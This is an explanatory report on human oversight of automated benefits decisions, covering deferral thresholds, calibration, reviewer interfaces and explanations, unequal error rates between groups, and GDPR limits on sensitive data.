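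*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys software that can decline to answer and distinguishes two reasons for declining. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike the ones the system learned from, such as a payslip in a format absent from the training data. In ambiguity rejection, the case looks familiar, but the system cannot reliably tell which answer is right. For example, two applicants may have identical records but different entitlements because the form has no question about who pays the rent. More training data of the same kind would not help the system tell them apart, because the records would still lack that fact.

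A scope limit mainly catches unfamiliar cases. It can be a simple filter in front of the software that sends unfamiliar applications straight to a person. Hendrickx and colleagues note that an organisation can add such a filter to an existing system and can easily see why it stopped a case. This suits an office that bought its software and cannot change it. But the filter is not based on the software's actual mistakes, so it will stop some cases the software would have got right and let through some familiar-looking cases the software gets wrong.

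The EDPS says that a system needs safeguards to keep it within its limits, and that telling staff about those limits is not enough. One of its examples is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. In the benefits office, a warning in the manual that the software is unsuitable for self-employed people would do little good if the software still decided their claims.

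Stopping a case when its inputs conflict is simpler still. If an applicant declares €400 a month but the bank record shows €900, a rule can detect the difference and stop the case. The rule needs no confidence score, so it also works in systems that only follow fixed rules. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared incomes in much the same way, but often sent a debt notice when it found a difference. The office also has to choose how large a difference stops a case. A tolerance of €1 would stop almost everyone with irregular pay, while one of €500 would let the software decide this applicant's claim on the wrong income.

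### Chow's rule

Most applications will pass these checks, and the office still has to decide how uncertain the software must be before a person reviews the case. The standard answer is Chow's rule, which dates to C. K. Chow's work in 1970. The office treats each review as equivalent to a fixed fraction of an error, *c*. The software estimates its chance of being wrong, *p*, and sends the case to a person if *p* is greater than *c*. If the software decides 100 cases that each have a 30% chance of error, the office can expect 30 errors. If the office considers reviewing those cases equivalent to 20 errors, review is the better choice.

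In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state the rule as a confidence threshold, with the system predicting only if it is at least 1 − *c* confident. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same threshold for yes-or-no questions. A *c* of 0.2 means that the benefits office considers one wrong decision as bad as five reviews. The software would then approve an applicant whose estimated chance of being entitled is above 80%, refuse one below 20% and defer everyone in between. An estimate of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%, so the scores have to be accurate mainly around the thresholds.

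The data cannot determine what *c* should be. Using a single value also means treating a wrongful refusal as no worse than a wrongful payment, though a refusal may lead to someone losing their home. To account for this, the office could let the software approve cases above 80% but refuse only those below 5%.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule, in its original form, assumes that whoever receives the case will get it right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) and called their approach "learning to defer". In their example, software is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment but the doctor is even worse, so the software should decide those cases despite its uncertainty.

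Under Mozannar and Sontag's rule, ignoring the cost of review, the system should defer to a reviewer only if its own expected error is at least as high as the reviewer's. With that cost included, the system should defer if *p* > *q* + *c*, where *p* is the system's chance of being wrong on the case, *q* is the reviewer's, and *c* is the cost of review.

Suppose the software has a 30% chance of being wrong about an applicant, a reviewer reading the same file has a 25% chance, and the office sets *c* at 0.1. Chow's rule would defer the case because 30% is more than 10%. The later rule would leave it with the software because 30% is less than 35%, the sum of the reviewer's 25% and the 10% set by the office. If the reviewer can phone the applicant and reduce their chance of error to 5%, the threshold falls to 15% and the case should go to the reviewer. Deferral is therefore much more useful when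 reviewers can find out things that the software cannot.

Madras and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prejudice. If a doctor's decisions are biased against a group, a less biased system should defer that group's cases to the doctor less often. This could reduce errors, and did in their experiments with simulated decision-makers. But the people reviewers treat worst would then be the least likely to have their cases considered by a person. An office that discovers such a bias would do better to retrain or replace the reviewers.

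The reviewer's error rate may also depend on the mix of cases the software sends. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". A system had deferred the pictures, and participants received no feedback. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when these made up half of the pictures, but 62% when they made up 90%. People also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when those were the more common kind.

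Pesenti and colleagues suspect that long runs of the same answer make people doubt their own judgment, although they call this part of their analysis exploratory. If nine in ten deferred applicants are entitled to benefits, a reviewer who has just approved 12 in a row may start looking for someone to refuse. The study involved galaxies, so the size of the effect may not carry over to benefit claims. The office should still measure its reviewers' performance on the cases they will receive, and tell them that the mix may be uneven.

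### Calibration and overconfidence

Both rules rely on the software's estimate of its own chance of error. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks can be accurate but poorly calibrated, and that a system calibrated for the whole population can still misjudge its chance of error for a particular group.

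An overconfident system sends too few cases to a person. Suppose the office sends every case below 90% confidence to a reviewer, and the software reports 95% confidence for each of 400 applicants with several short jobs. The office expects 20 errors and reviews none of these cases. If the software is right only 85% of the time for this group, there will be 60 errors. With calibrated scores, all 400 cases would have gone to a reviewer.

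The office could instead review the 1,000 cases each month in which the software is least confident, whatever their scores, which would also keep the workload steady. If the software overstates its confidence by the same amount for everyone, the order of cases stays the same and the same applicants reach a reviewer. But if it is overconfident mainly about unusual records, those applicants move down the list and others are reviewed in their place. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) recommends validating the chosen rate of deferral to check that a system does not rely heavily on unreliable predictions. The office would have to do this separately for applicants with unusual records, since good results for the majority could hide the problem.

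### Reviewing the 1,000 least confident cases

Suppose the 1,000 lowest-confidence cases contain 300 of the office's 500 errors, and reviewers can spend 30 minutes on each case. Uncertain cases are probably harder than average, so assume that reviewers catch 70% of these errors, less than the 80% assumed earlier for half-hour reviews of unusual records. Assume also that they wrongly change 3% of the 700 correct decisions.

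| | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Cases the software decided alone | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers missed | 90 |
| Correct decisions that reviewers spoiled | 21 |
| Total after review | 311 |

The office would have made 500 errors without review and 445 with three-minute checks of every application. Deferral does better largely because 30% of the deferred cases contain errors, compared with 5% of all applications. If reviewers wrongly changed 3% of correct decisions across all 10,000 applications, they would add 285 errors and have to catch 57% of the existing ones to break even. At the same 3% rate, reviewers who saw only the deferred cases would have to catch 7% of the errors among them.

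### Errors the software is sure about

The calculation so far does not show which applicants benefit. For example, only 60 of the 300 errors the software flags might involve people with unusual records. The table also leaves out the 21 decisions reviewers wrongly change.

| | Unusual records | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 150 | 350 |
| Errors the software flags | 60 | 240 |
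| Errors reviewers catch | 42 | 168 |
| Wrong decisions left | 108 | 182 |
| Error rate before review | 15% | 3.9% |
| Error rate after review | 10.8% | 2.0% |

Both groups get fewer wrong decisions, but applicants with unusual records were 3.9 times as likely as others to get one and are now 5.3 times as likely. The software flagged 69% of its errors about ordinary applicants and only 40% of its errors about unusual ones. If it had flagged 60% in each group, the ratio would have stayed at 3.9.

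Reviewers now correct 48% of the errors about ordinary applicants but 28% of those about applicants with unusual records, who had a higher error rate to begin with. Review does narrow the gap between the two groups' error rates, from 11.1 to 8.8 percentage points, and applicants with unusual records would not be better off without the reviews.

The office could also use the same 500 hours to check every unusual record. If reviewers catch 70% of errors and spoil 3% of correct decisions, about 420 wrong decisions would remain. The error rate would be 7.1% for unusual records and 3.9% for everyone else. This would treat the two groups more equally than deferral by confidence, but the office would make about 109 more errors a month. Neither option is neutral, and an office that looks only at total errors will not notice that it is choosing between fewer errors and more equal treatment.

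Real systems behave like the one in the table. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested software on five collections of photos, texts and X-rays, and let it decline the cases it was least sure about. Average accuracy rose in all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or lost accuracy. In one collection of texts, declining half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. In a collection of celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as the software declined more cases.

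The X-rays show how software can be confidently wrong. The task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Software can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. These include undiagnosed and untreated patients, who most need the software to find the fluid. A confidence threshold does not send their cases to a person if the software rates them as healthy with high confidence.

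Jones and colleagues had more success when they first trained the software to be about equally accurate for each group. Declining cases then helped every group. However, this training requires data on each person's group, which the office may not have or may need legal grounds to use. A later set of tests, *FairlyUncertain* (2024), also found that declining cases reduces the overall error rate but does not make outcomes more balanced between demographic groups.

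### Longer waits

Deferral can also harm people when the software's uncertainty about them is justified. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, note that the system has less evidence about small groups, so a confidence threshold tends to defer their cases most often. In a widely used set of American census records, 37% of non-white people belonged to groups of 25 or fewer people with identical records, compared with 9% of white people.

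Suppose 600 of the 1,000 deferred applicants have unusual records and 400 have ordinary ones. A review takes 20 days, while the software decides the other cases the same day. Applicants with unusual records then wait an average of 12 days, and everyone else waits an average of less than one. Of the 1,000 deferred applicants, 700 already had a correct decision and are waiting only for someone to confirm it.

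An error rate doesn't measure this delay, even though 20 days without benefits can mean missed rent. An office that reviews every unusual record would make all 1,000 of those applicants wait. It could pay people provisionally when the software's result favours approval, or set a deadline for reviews. Letting applicants choose a slower process without AI, as Canada's accessibility standard would for people with disabilities, avoids imposing the delay on them. But someone with no money for food may accept the faster decision even if it is more likely to be wrong.

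*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* warns that patterns of deferral in a loan system could leak demographic information about applicants. If nearly everyone with foreign documents goes to manual review, someone who learns that an application is "under review" can make a fair guess about the applicant's background.

### Indirect discrimination and the yellow flag

Sargeant and colleagues consider whether such unequal treatment could be unlawful under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They examine decision support, in which a person decides every case. Under "selective abstention", the software hides a prediction from that person if it is too uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is zero when the predicted chance is 0% or 100% and highest when it is 50%. The benefits office's software instead decides cases alone when its predictions are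 confident, but there too, applicants with uncertain predictions go through a separate process.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to be direct discrimination, because uncertainty has many causes and is not a close enough proxy for belonging to a protected group.

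Indirect discrimination is the more serious risk. It occurs when a neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify the rule as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold for loans can discriminate in this way. Applicants from groups poorly represented in credit data go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. The lender could say it wants to avoid errors, but it would need evidence that unaided officers make fewer of them. It would also have to explain why it did not use a less discriminatory method, such as recalibrating the software.

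Sargeant and colleagues prefer "selective friction", in which the person sees every prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Everyone goes through the same process, and the person still gets any useful information in the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues consider this easier to defend in law, but they do not claim that it leads to better decisions. They worry most about a loan officer refusing an applicant because of the flag when the uncertain prediction favoured approval. They cite Angelova and colleagues, who found that most bail judges did no better than chance when they overrode an algorithm's recommendation. Loan officers may perform differently.

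The legal argument for the flag is persuasive where a person already decides every case. The flag cannot replace deferral in the benefits office, because having a person review all 10,000 applications would again leave only three minutes for each. The flag could also help an organisation avoid the UK's safeguards for automated decisions, which might not apply if a reviewer who sees a warning but always agrees with the software looks meaningfully involved. Sargeant and colleagues therefore want organisations to log the uncertainty, whether a flag appeared, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed.

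They also think a public authority is unlikely to meet its equality duty if it buys a system without asking the supplier about calibration within groups. But neither the Equality Act nor Recital 71 of the GDPR lists irregular income among the characteristics it protects.

### Attempts at fairer deferral

O'Neill and Costello propose deferring a case only when the evidence rules out both possible answers. If 100 people have identical records and 50 of them reoffend, predicting the same outcome for all 100 will be wrong for half. In American data on defendants, O'Neill and Costello found a group of 126 people with the same recorded characteristics, 45% of whom reoffended within two years. Three standard models predicted that none of them would reoffend. The proposed method would make no prediction for anyone in the group, and its users could send the cases to a person.

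The method would defer about 10% of cases in the data on defendants, 11% in a set of bank marketing records and 50% in the census records. It was more accurate than the standard models on the cases it decided, but O'Neill and Costello measured this on the same data the method had drawn its evidence from.

When few people share an applicant's record, the method tries to find an answer consistent with the larger groups they belong to, rather than deferring the case for that reason alone. This would shorten waits for people with unusual records, but it would also judge them by people who are only partly like them. That is uncomfortably close to the statistical discrimination that the Canadian standard warns about.

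In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) train a separate model for each group of patients, such as men and women. Another part of the system then assigns each image to one or more of these models, a clinician, or both. This part is trained with group data but does not need a patient's group to assign an image. A hospital can set the minimum share of cases that the models must handle, based on how much time its clinicians have.

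Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four collections of medical images. They scored each method on how well it separated healthy from sick patients, subtracted points for differences between groups, and averaged the result over different levels of clinician involvement. Their system beat the next-best method on each collection by 1.1 to 1.6 points out of 100.

The clinicians in these tests were simulations that made random errors and were usually a little more accurate than the AI. Zhang and colleagues present them as a way to compare methods, not as a model of clinical behaviour. Real reviewers find some cases harder than others, and may do worse when most of their cases have the same answer. The results suggest that a system can allocate cases more fairly without information about who each patient is, but a benefits office could not rely on them to predict how its own reviewers would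 perform.

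## What the reviewer is shown

Reviewers learn most of what they know about a case from the screen. Suppose benefits software recommends refusing an applicant who had three short jobs last year and whose latest bank statement shows a payment of €900. The payment was a loan from a sister, so the refusal would be wrong. Whether the reviewer notices depends partly on how the screen explains the recommendation, how certain the recommendation appears, when it appears and which details the screen hides.

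### Explaining one refusal

A feature-weight explanation divides the software's result among the facts in the file. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the difference between the software's estimate for this applicant and its average estimate. If the software gives applicants a 70% chance of being entitled on average and gives this one 10%, SHAP divides the 60-point difference among the facts. To calculate each fact's share, it runs the software with and without that fact and replaces each missing fact with values from other applicants' records.

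| Facts from this applicant's file | Estimated chance of entitlement |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70% |
| Bank payment only | 30% |
| Short jobs only | 60% |
| Both | 10% |

Adding the payment lowers the estimate by 40 points if it is added first and by 50 if it is added after the short jobs. SHAP averages over every possible order, so the payment gets a weight of −45 points and the short jobs get −15, which together make up the gap of 60. With 20 facts there would be over a million combinations, so SHAP tools often estimate the averages from a sample.

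LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs each one through the software. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that each extra €100 in the bank record lowers the estimate by four points. It holds only for applications very similar to the original, and a second run with different copies can produce a different formula.

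A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the result. The software tries altered versions of the application until it finds a similar one that it would approve, such as the same file with a payment of €350. This shows the reviewer what to check. But several changes might reverse the result, and the one on the screen may involve a fact that is already correct.

None of these methods can show that the €900 was a loan, because that fact is not in the file. They describe how the software used the information it had, so a decision can be wrong even when its explanation is accurate. The EDPS also warns that explanations tend to clarify routine decisions and may not show a model's limits in unusual cases, where reviewers most need to know about them.

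### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. The EDPS gives rule-based systems and decision trees as examples, and notes that many scholars prefer them for high-stakes decisions. Suppose the office's software followed the rule "treat the largest payment in the latest statement as monthly income". Anyone reading the rule could see that it would misjudge every applicant with a one-off payment. A reviewer with SHAP weights would see only that the payment counted heavily in this file, and might have to review dozens of files to notice the pattern.

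Readable models suit benefits decisions well, since the law on entitlement already consists largely of rules. More complex models may be better at some tasks, such as reading a scanned payslip. The office could use one for that and leave the entitlement decision to readable rules. But a decision tree with hundreds of branches is hardly readable, and even a reviewer who understands every rule will not learn about the loan without asking the applicant.

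### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients in short case descriptions. The clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. In the same year, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

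Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had more encouraging results from five studies with 731 people. According to *AI Watchdog*'s (2026) summary, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This may help to reconcile the findings, because an explanation can be easy to read but hard to check. A reviewer can read "Income too high" in a second, but has to go through the bank statements to verify it. "€900 received on 3 March, no similar payment in January or February" takes little longer to read and shows the reviewer where the likely mistake is.

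Newer experiments fit this account fairly well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on two kinds of problem, using an AI that was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, people working alone got 24.6% right. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding a written explanation made no significant difference. On verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw these explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer.

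A likely reason for the difference is that people could compare a written argument with the wording of the logic question, whereas most could not solve the puzzles and had little to check the explanation against. With only 20 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain. Even the best-supported group missed more than half of the AI's errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a similar result, in which explanations that cited specific evidence from a question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%.

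Explanations helped less in a larger experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. Explanations improved accuracy overall, but they also made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 301 people in which longer explanations increased people's confidence in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

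However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published studies, cites one in which explanations helped clinicians overall, counting both the correct recommendations they accepted and the incorrect ones they rejected. The benefits office therefore has a reason to show explanations that lead to a document the reviewer can open, but much less reason to expect a chart of feature weights to protect applicants.

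An easier option is to give reviewers a general warning about the software's weaknesses. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, participants wanted to know what the AI was capable of and how it reached its decisions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI when diagnosing invented syndromes in a simulated task. But in the European Commission's experiment, the generic model still shifted professionals' choices when they were warned that it might lead to discrimination. A specific warning, such as "This system often misreads foreign payslips", may work better because the reviewer then knows where to look.

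### Showing how sure the software is

Confidence scores can be used to choose which cases go to a reviewer. Showing the reviewer those scores is a separate safeguard, and the evidence for it is weaker. It is meant to encourage people to accept strong recommendations and examine weak ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions did not improve. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing that its confidence was low did not help them find the right answer.

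The results vary between tasks. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, people who saw the AI's probabilities for each possible answer were the most accurate, though their lead over people given other kinds of support could be due to chance. On the logic questions, people shown the probabilities had the lowest accuracy, at 47%. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing an AI's confidence helped users follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A low confidence score may help a benefits reviewer more than someone solving a puzzle, because the reviewer can phone the applicant.

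An AI's confidence scores are often too high, but people can learn to discount them. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people a series of AI answers with confidence scores and asked whether each answer was right. With an overconfident AI, participants accepted 62% of its errors in the first ten of 50 rounds and 19% in the last ten. When high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

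Participants learned after every round whether they had been right, which reviewers in the benefits office rarely do. The office could provide this feedback in training by using closed cases with known answers. The training would need to include plenty of unusual records, because a reviewer who has learned how far to trust the scores in ordinary cases may still trust them too much in unusual ones, where the software is most overconfident.

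The AP points out that a risk score of 0.5 means little without context, and that showing a score in red can suggest fraud where there is none. The office could instead display "in past checks, 85 of 100 refusals like this one were correct", if it had measured this for similar applicants.

Signs of agreement need the same care. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. People still followed its advice more often when they were shown that the assessments agreed, but showing disagreement did not change how often they followed it. A benefits screen with green ticks beside "bank record" and "tax record" could have a similar effect, even if both records contain the same mistake.

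### Judging before seeing the answer

A recommendation can lead reviewers to make errors they would have avoided alone. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested this with 125 Los Angeles caseworkers who help people with benefits. The caseworkers answered difficult questions about food assistance, some with chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the team controlled. Those without suggestions got 49% right. Suggestions from the most accurate chatbots added 27 percentage points, but on the easiest questions a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds.

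Evidence that an AI system is wrong does not always undo its influence on reviewers. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw an AI system label some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Although the patients' recoveries showed that the label was wrong, the physicians gave those patients the treatment more often and rated it as more effective for them, even in an experiment where the treatment helped nobody.

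One remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before seeing the software's. The EDPS suggests this for tasks that are not urgent. Researchers call it a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. According to *AI Watchdog*, in one-off decisions such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, but three versions failed when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

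A randomised trial with 70 doctors found no overall advantage in answering before consulting an AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had some doctors diagnose complex cases with an AI from the start, while others answered alone and then consulted it. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85%. The others scored 75% alone and 82% after consulting it. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but doctors who used the AI from the start did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

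The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it usually helped. Average scores are therefore little evidence of whether judging first protects patients when the AI is wrong, which is the main reason to judge first. The trial also showed a problem specific to chatbots. The AI was instructed to analyse each case independently, but its answers seemed to be influenced by the doctor's. An office using a chatbot would need to get the chatbot's answer before showing it the reviewer's.

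The doctors who judged first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others. When Everett and colleagues excluded participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%. If the benefits office's 15-minute checks also took 15% longer, its 500 hours would cover roughly 1,750 applications instead of 2,000.

Reviewers who commit to an answer may also reject good advice that conflicts with it. In another of Cohen and colleagues' studies, 27 people solved puzzles before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. Each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. About 49% of the group's final answers were right, although participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

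The benefits office should probably reserve this method for cases that get a full review, because a reviewer with three minutes cannot form their own view before seeing the recommendation. When the software defers a case because it is uncertain, its recommendation is less valuable, so delaying it does little harm.

The order of cases can also affect people. The AP gives the example of a list sorted alphabetically by town, where someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer. Shuffling the list would avoid this.

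### Hiding data without hiding the error

A reviewer needs to see enough of the file to find a mistake, but extra details reduce the applicant's privacy and may prejudice the reviewer. An applicant's religion and photograph don't affect whether €900 was income, so the screen can hide them. The EDPS checklist recommends this, and Jobindex does it with candidates' photos.

Leaving out a detail is risky because it may be irrelevant in almost every case but decisive in a few. One of Gosciak and colleagues' questions is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An older client receiving certain benefits can, but an adult under 60 with no legally recognised disability cannot. If the screen doesn't show the client's age and disability status, even an excellent reviewer has to guess.

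Only 25 of the 770 questions in the full collection depend on such combinations of personal details. Hiding those details would not change the correct answer to the other 745. An office that measured only average accuracy might well conclude that masking was harmless, even though applicants with unusual circumstances would lose out.

Masking too much data can also undermine the reviewer's legal role, since a reviewer who cannot consider all the relevant data may not count as involved in the decision. The AP notes that relevant data can include data the algorithm did not use, but it does not want reviewers to collect whatever they like. Data protection law limits the use of unnecessary and sensitive data, and applicants may find requests for more information unpleasant.

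Often the screen can show the fact that the rule requires and hide the personal detail behind it. The AP gives the example of an address field left empty because the person's home address is protected, which an algorithm may misinterpret. A reviewer needs to know that there is a valid reason for the gap, but not where the person lives. The benefits office might arrange access like this:

| Detail | What every reviewer sees | Who can see more |
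|---|---|---|
| Religion, photograph | Nothing | Nobody reviewing income |
| Bank records | Payments in the months under review | The same reviewer, if a payment looks unusual |
| Disability | "Medical travel costs may be deductible" | A specialist, if the deduction is in doubt |
| Protected address | "Address verified and withheld" | A small team that handles protected addresses |

This is role-based access, in which a person's job determines what they can open. One weakness is that the person or software producing the short version can get it wrong. If the software misreads a medical certificate and the screen shows "no deduction", a reviewer without access to the certificate cannot find the error. Reviewers therefore need a quick way to ask the specialist to check, and the applicant needs a way to point out the mistake.

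An access log records who opened which data and when. It can deter a reviewer from looking up a neighbour, and may reveal that someone opens nationality records only when the software recommends approval, but only if somebody examines the log. Logging can also discourage legitimate checks. In Polish job centres, a warning that the system recorded every change had a similar effect. Asking reviewers to choose a reason from a short list would deter them less than asking them to write a justification.

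The benefits office can test which details influence its reviewers. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* offers a suitable design. Participants read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line and chose whether to send medical help or contact the police. The researchers randomly varied the caller's race and religion, so participants could see the same emergency with different callers. The office could vary nationality in invented applications in the same way, and hide it from reviewers where it affects decisions but isn't relevant.

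### Screens for disabled reviewers

Reviewers may be disabled, and a screen that works badly for them also weakens applicants' protection. The EDPS checklist calls for usability and accessibility tests with representative operators. If approving takes one keystroke but overriding requires precise mouse control, a reviewer with limited hand movement has a physical reason to accept the software's answer.

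Visual safeguards can fail completely for some reviewers. A colour-blind reviewer may not notice a yellow warning flag, and a blind reviewer cannot use a chart of feature weights, so both need the same information in text. Screen-reading software usually presents a page in sequence, so if the recommendation is at the top, a blind reviewer may hear it first every time, while a sighted reviewer can skip it and begin with the bank statements.

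Working with assistive software can also take longer. The EDPS advises organisations to measure operators' average reaction time, but an average can hide a reviewer who needs five minutes for what others do in three. If the office sets everyone the same quota, that reviewer has to check less of each file, and their applicants get a weaker review.

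## Testing for unequal errors while protecting sensitive data

Suppose ten reviewers share the benefits office's 10,000 monthly applications equally. Each sees about 100 applications from people with unusual records and 900 from other people. The software has wrongly decided 15 of the 100 and 35 of the 900. A reviewer who knew which decisions were wrong could calculate that the error rate is almost four times as high for people with unusual records. But the errors are scattered over a month, and each refusal comes with a plausible reason. If the screen hides nationality and religion, as it often should, the reviewer cannot even sort the cases into groups.

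Unequal errors become visible only when somebody counts errors across many decisions, so the office has to build bias testing into the system. South Wales Police had an officer check each facial recognition match, but the Court of Appeal still expected the force to find out whether the software was biased. The group data used for this testing would also show whether deferral makes some groups wait longer than others. Such checks are uncommon, and Sargeant and colleagues note that developers rarely assess whether a model's confidence is reliable for the whole population, let alone within each group.

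### Two measures that can disagree

The ratio of approval rates is the share of one group that the software approves, divided by the share of another group that it approves. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, which computer scientists call demographic parity. The Jobindex study compared women and men using a ratio of this kind. American guidelines on hiring have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign since 1978.

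Among people who were entitled to a yes, the gap in wrongful refusals is the share the software refused in one group minus the share it refused in the other. When the gap is zero, the software meets a standard called equal opportunity.

The table gives two invented versions of the group with unusual records. In version A, many people in the group are entitled, and the software makes its usual 150 errors about the group. In version B, fewer are entitled, and better software makes only 34 errors.

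| | Ordinary records | Unusual records, version A | Unusual records, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Entitled | 6,300 | 800 | 500 |
| Entitled but refused | 210 | 130 | 17 |
| Not entitled but approved | 140 | 20 | 17 |
| Approval rate | 69% | 69% | 50% |
| Share of entitled people refused | 3.3% | 16.3% | 3.4% |

In version A, the software refuses about one in six entitled people with unusual records, even though the ratio of approval rates is a seemingly perfect 1.0. Entitled people in both groups run the same risk of refusal in version B, but the ratio is 0.72, which looks like discrimination. Raising the approval rate in version B to 69% would mean approving about 192 more people. Only 17 were wrongly refused, so at least 175 of the new approvals would go to people with no right to the money. Even software that makes no mistakes will fail the test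 of equal approval rates whenever the share of entitled people differs between two groups.

For benefits, where the law determines who is entitled, the gap between groups in wrongful refusals is the better measure, but it takes more work because someone has to establish the right answer in a sample of cases. The ratio of the groups' selection rates requires only the decisions and each person's group, so it suits hiring, where there is often no agreed right answer. Neither measure counts people who never applied because the form put them off.

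*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the Act mainly for warning against unfair bias without specifying how to measure it. A provider can therefore report whichever measure makes its software look better, so a deployer would do well to ask for both measures.

### Why deleting gender or ethnicity fails

One precaution is to keep group data out of the software, as the European Commission's researchers did with gender and nationality in their "fair" model. However, other facts in the file, called proxies, can stand in for the missing data.

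*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives a fictional example based on a real audit of the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live with their parents get less money, so the agency uses software to look for students who falsely claim to have moved out. The software considers the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home, but not ethnicity. If students from some ethnic groups more often live close to their parents, the software will still flag them more often, including those who are honest. To find this out, the agency has to obtain data on the students' ethnicity and compare it with the three factors.

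The effect can be large. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 entitled benefit applicants were born abroad. Of these, 70 have foreign payslips, as do 30 of the other 900. Software that has no data on country of birth wrongly refuses 20% of the entitled applicants with foreign payslips and 3% of the other entitled applicants. It therefore refuses 14.9% of the entitled applicants born abroad and 3.6% of those born in the country.

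Removing the payslips as well would not be a good solution, since the office needs them to calculate income. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes ignoring sensitive attributes as ineffective against bias, and treats the shortage of data on them as an obstacle to fair AI. Hiding ethnicity from the software can still be sensible because it prevents the crudest kind of discrimination, but it leaves the office unable to tell whether any other kind remains.

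### What Article 9 of the GDPR forbids

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. The special categories are data about a person's health, race or ethnicity, religion and other beliefs, political views, union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. EU equality law protects six characteristics, and van Bekkum points out that four of them fall into these categories: ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Age and gender do not, so the office can test for bias against women or older people under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

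A serious argument for the prohibition is that an organisation cannot discriminate on the basis of something it cannot find out. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) mentions an interpretation of the GDPR along these lines, as "preventive protection against discrimination". The prohibition works well against a prejudiced clerk but badly against software that has picked up a proxy for religion, which can disadvantage people of one religion even when nobody in the organisation knows anyone's religion. Another reason for the prohibition is that someone could steal a list of applicants' religions, or a later government could use it for another purpose.

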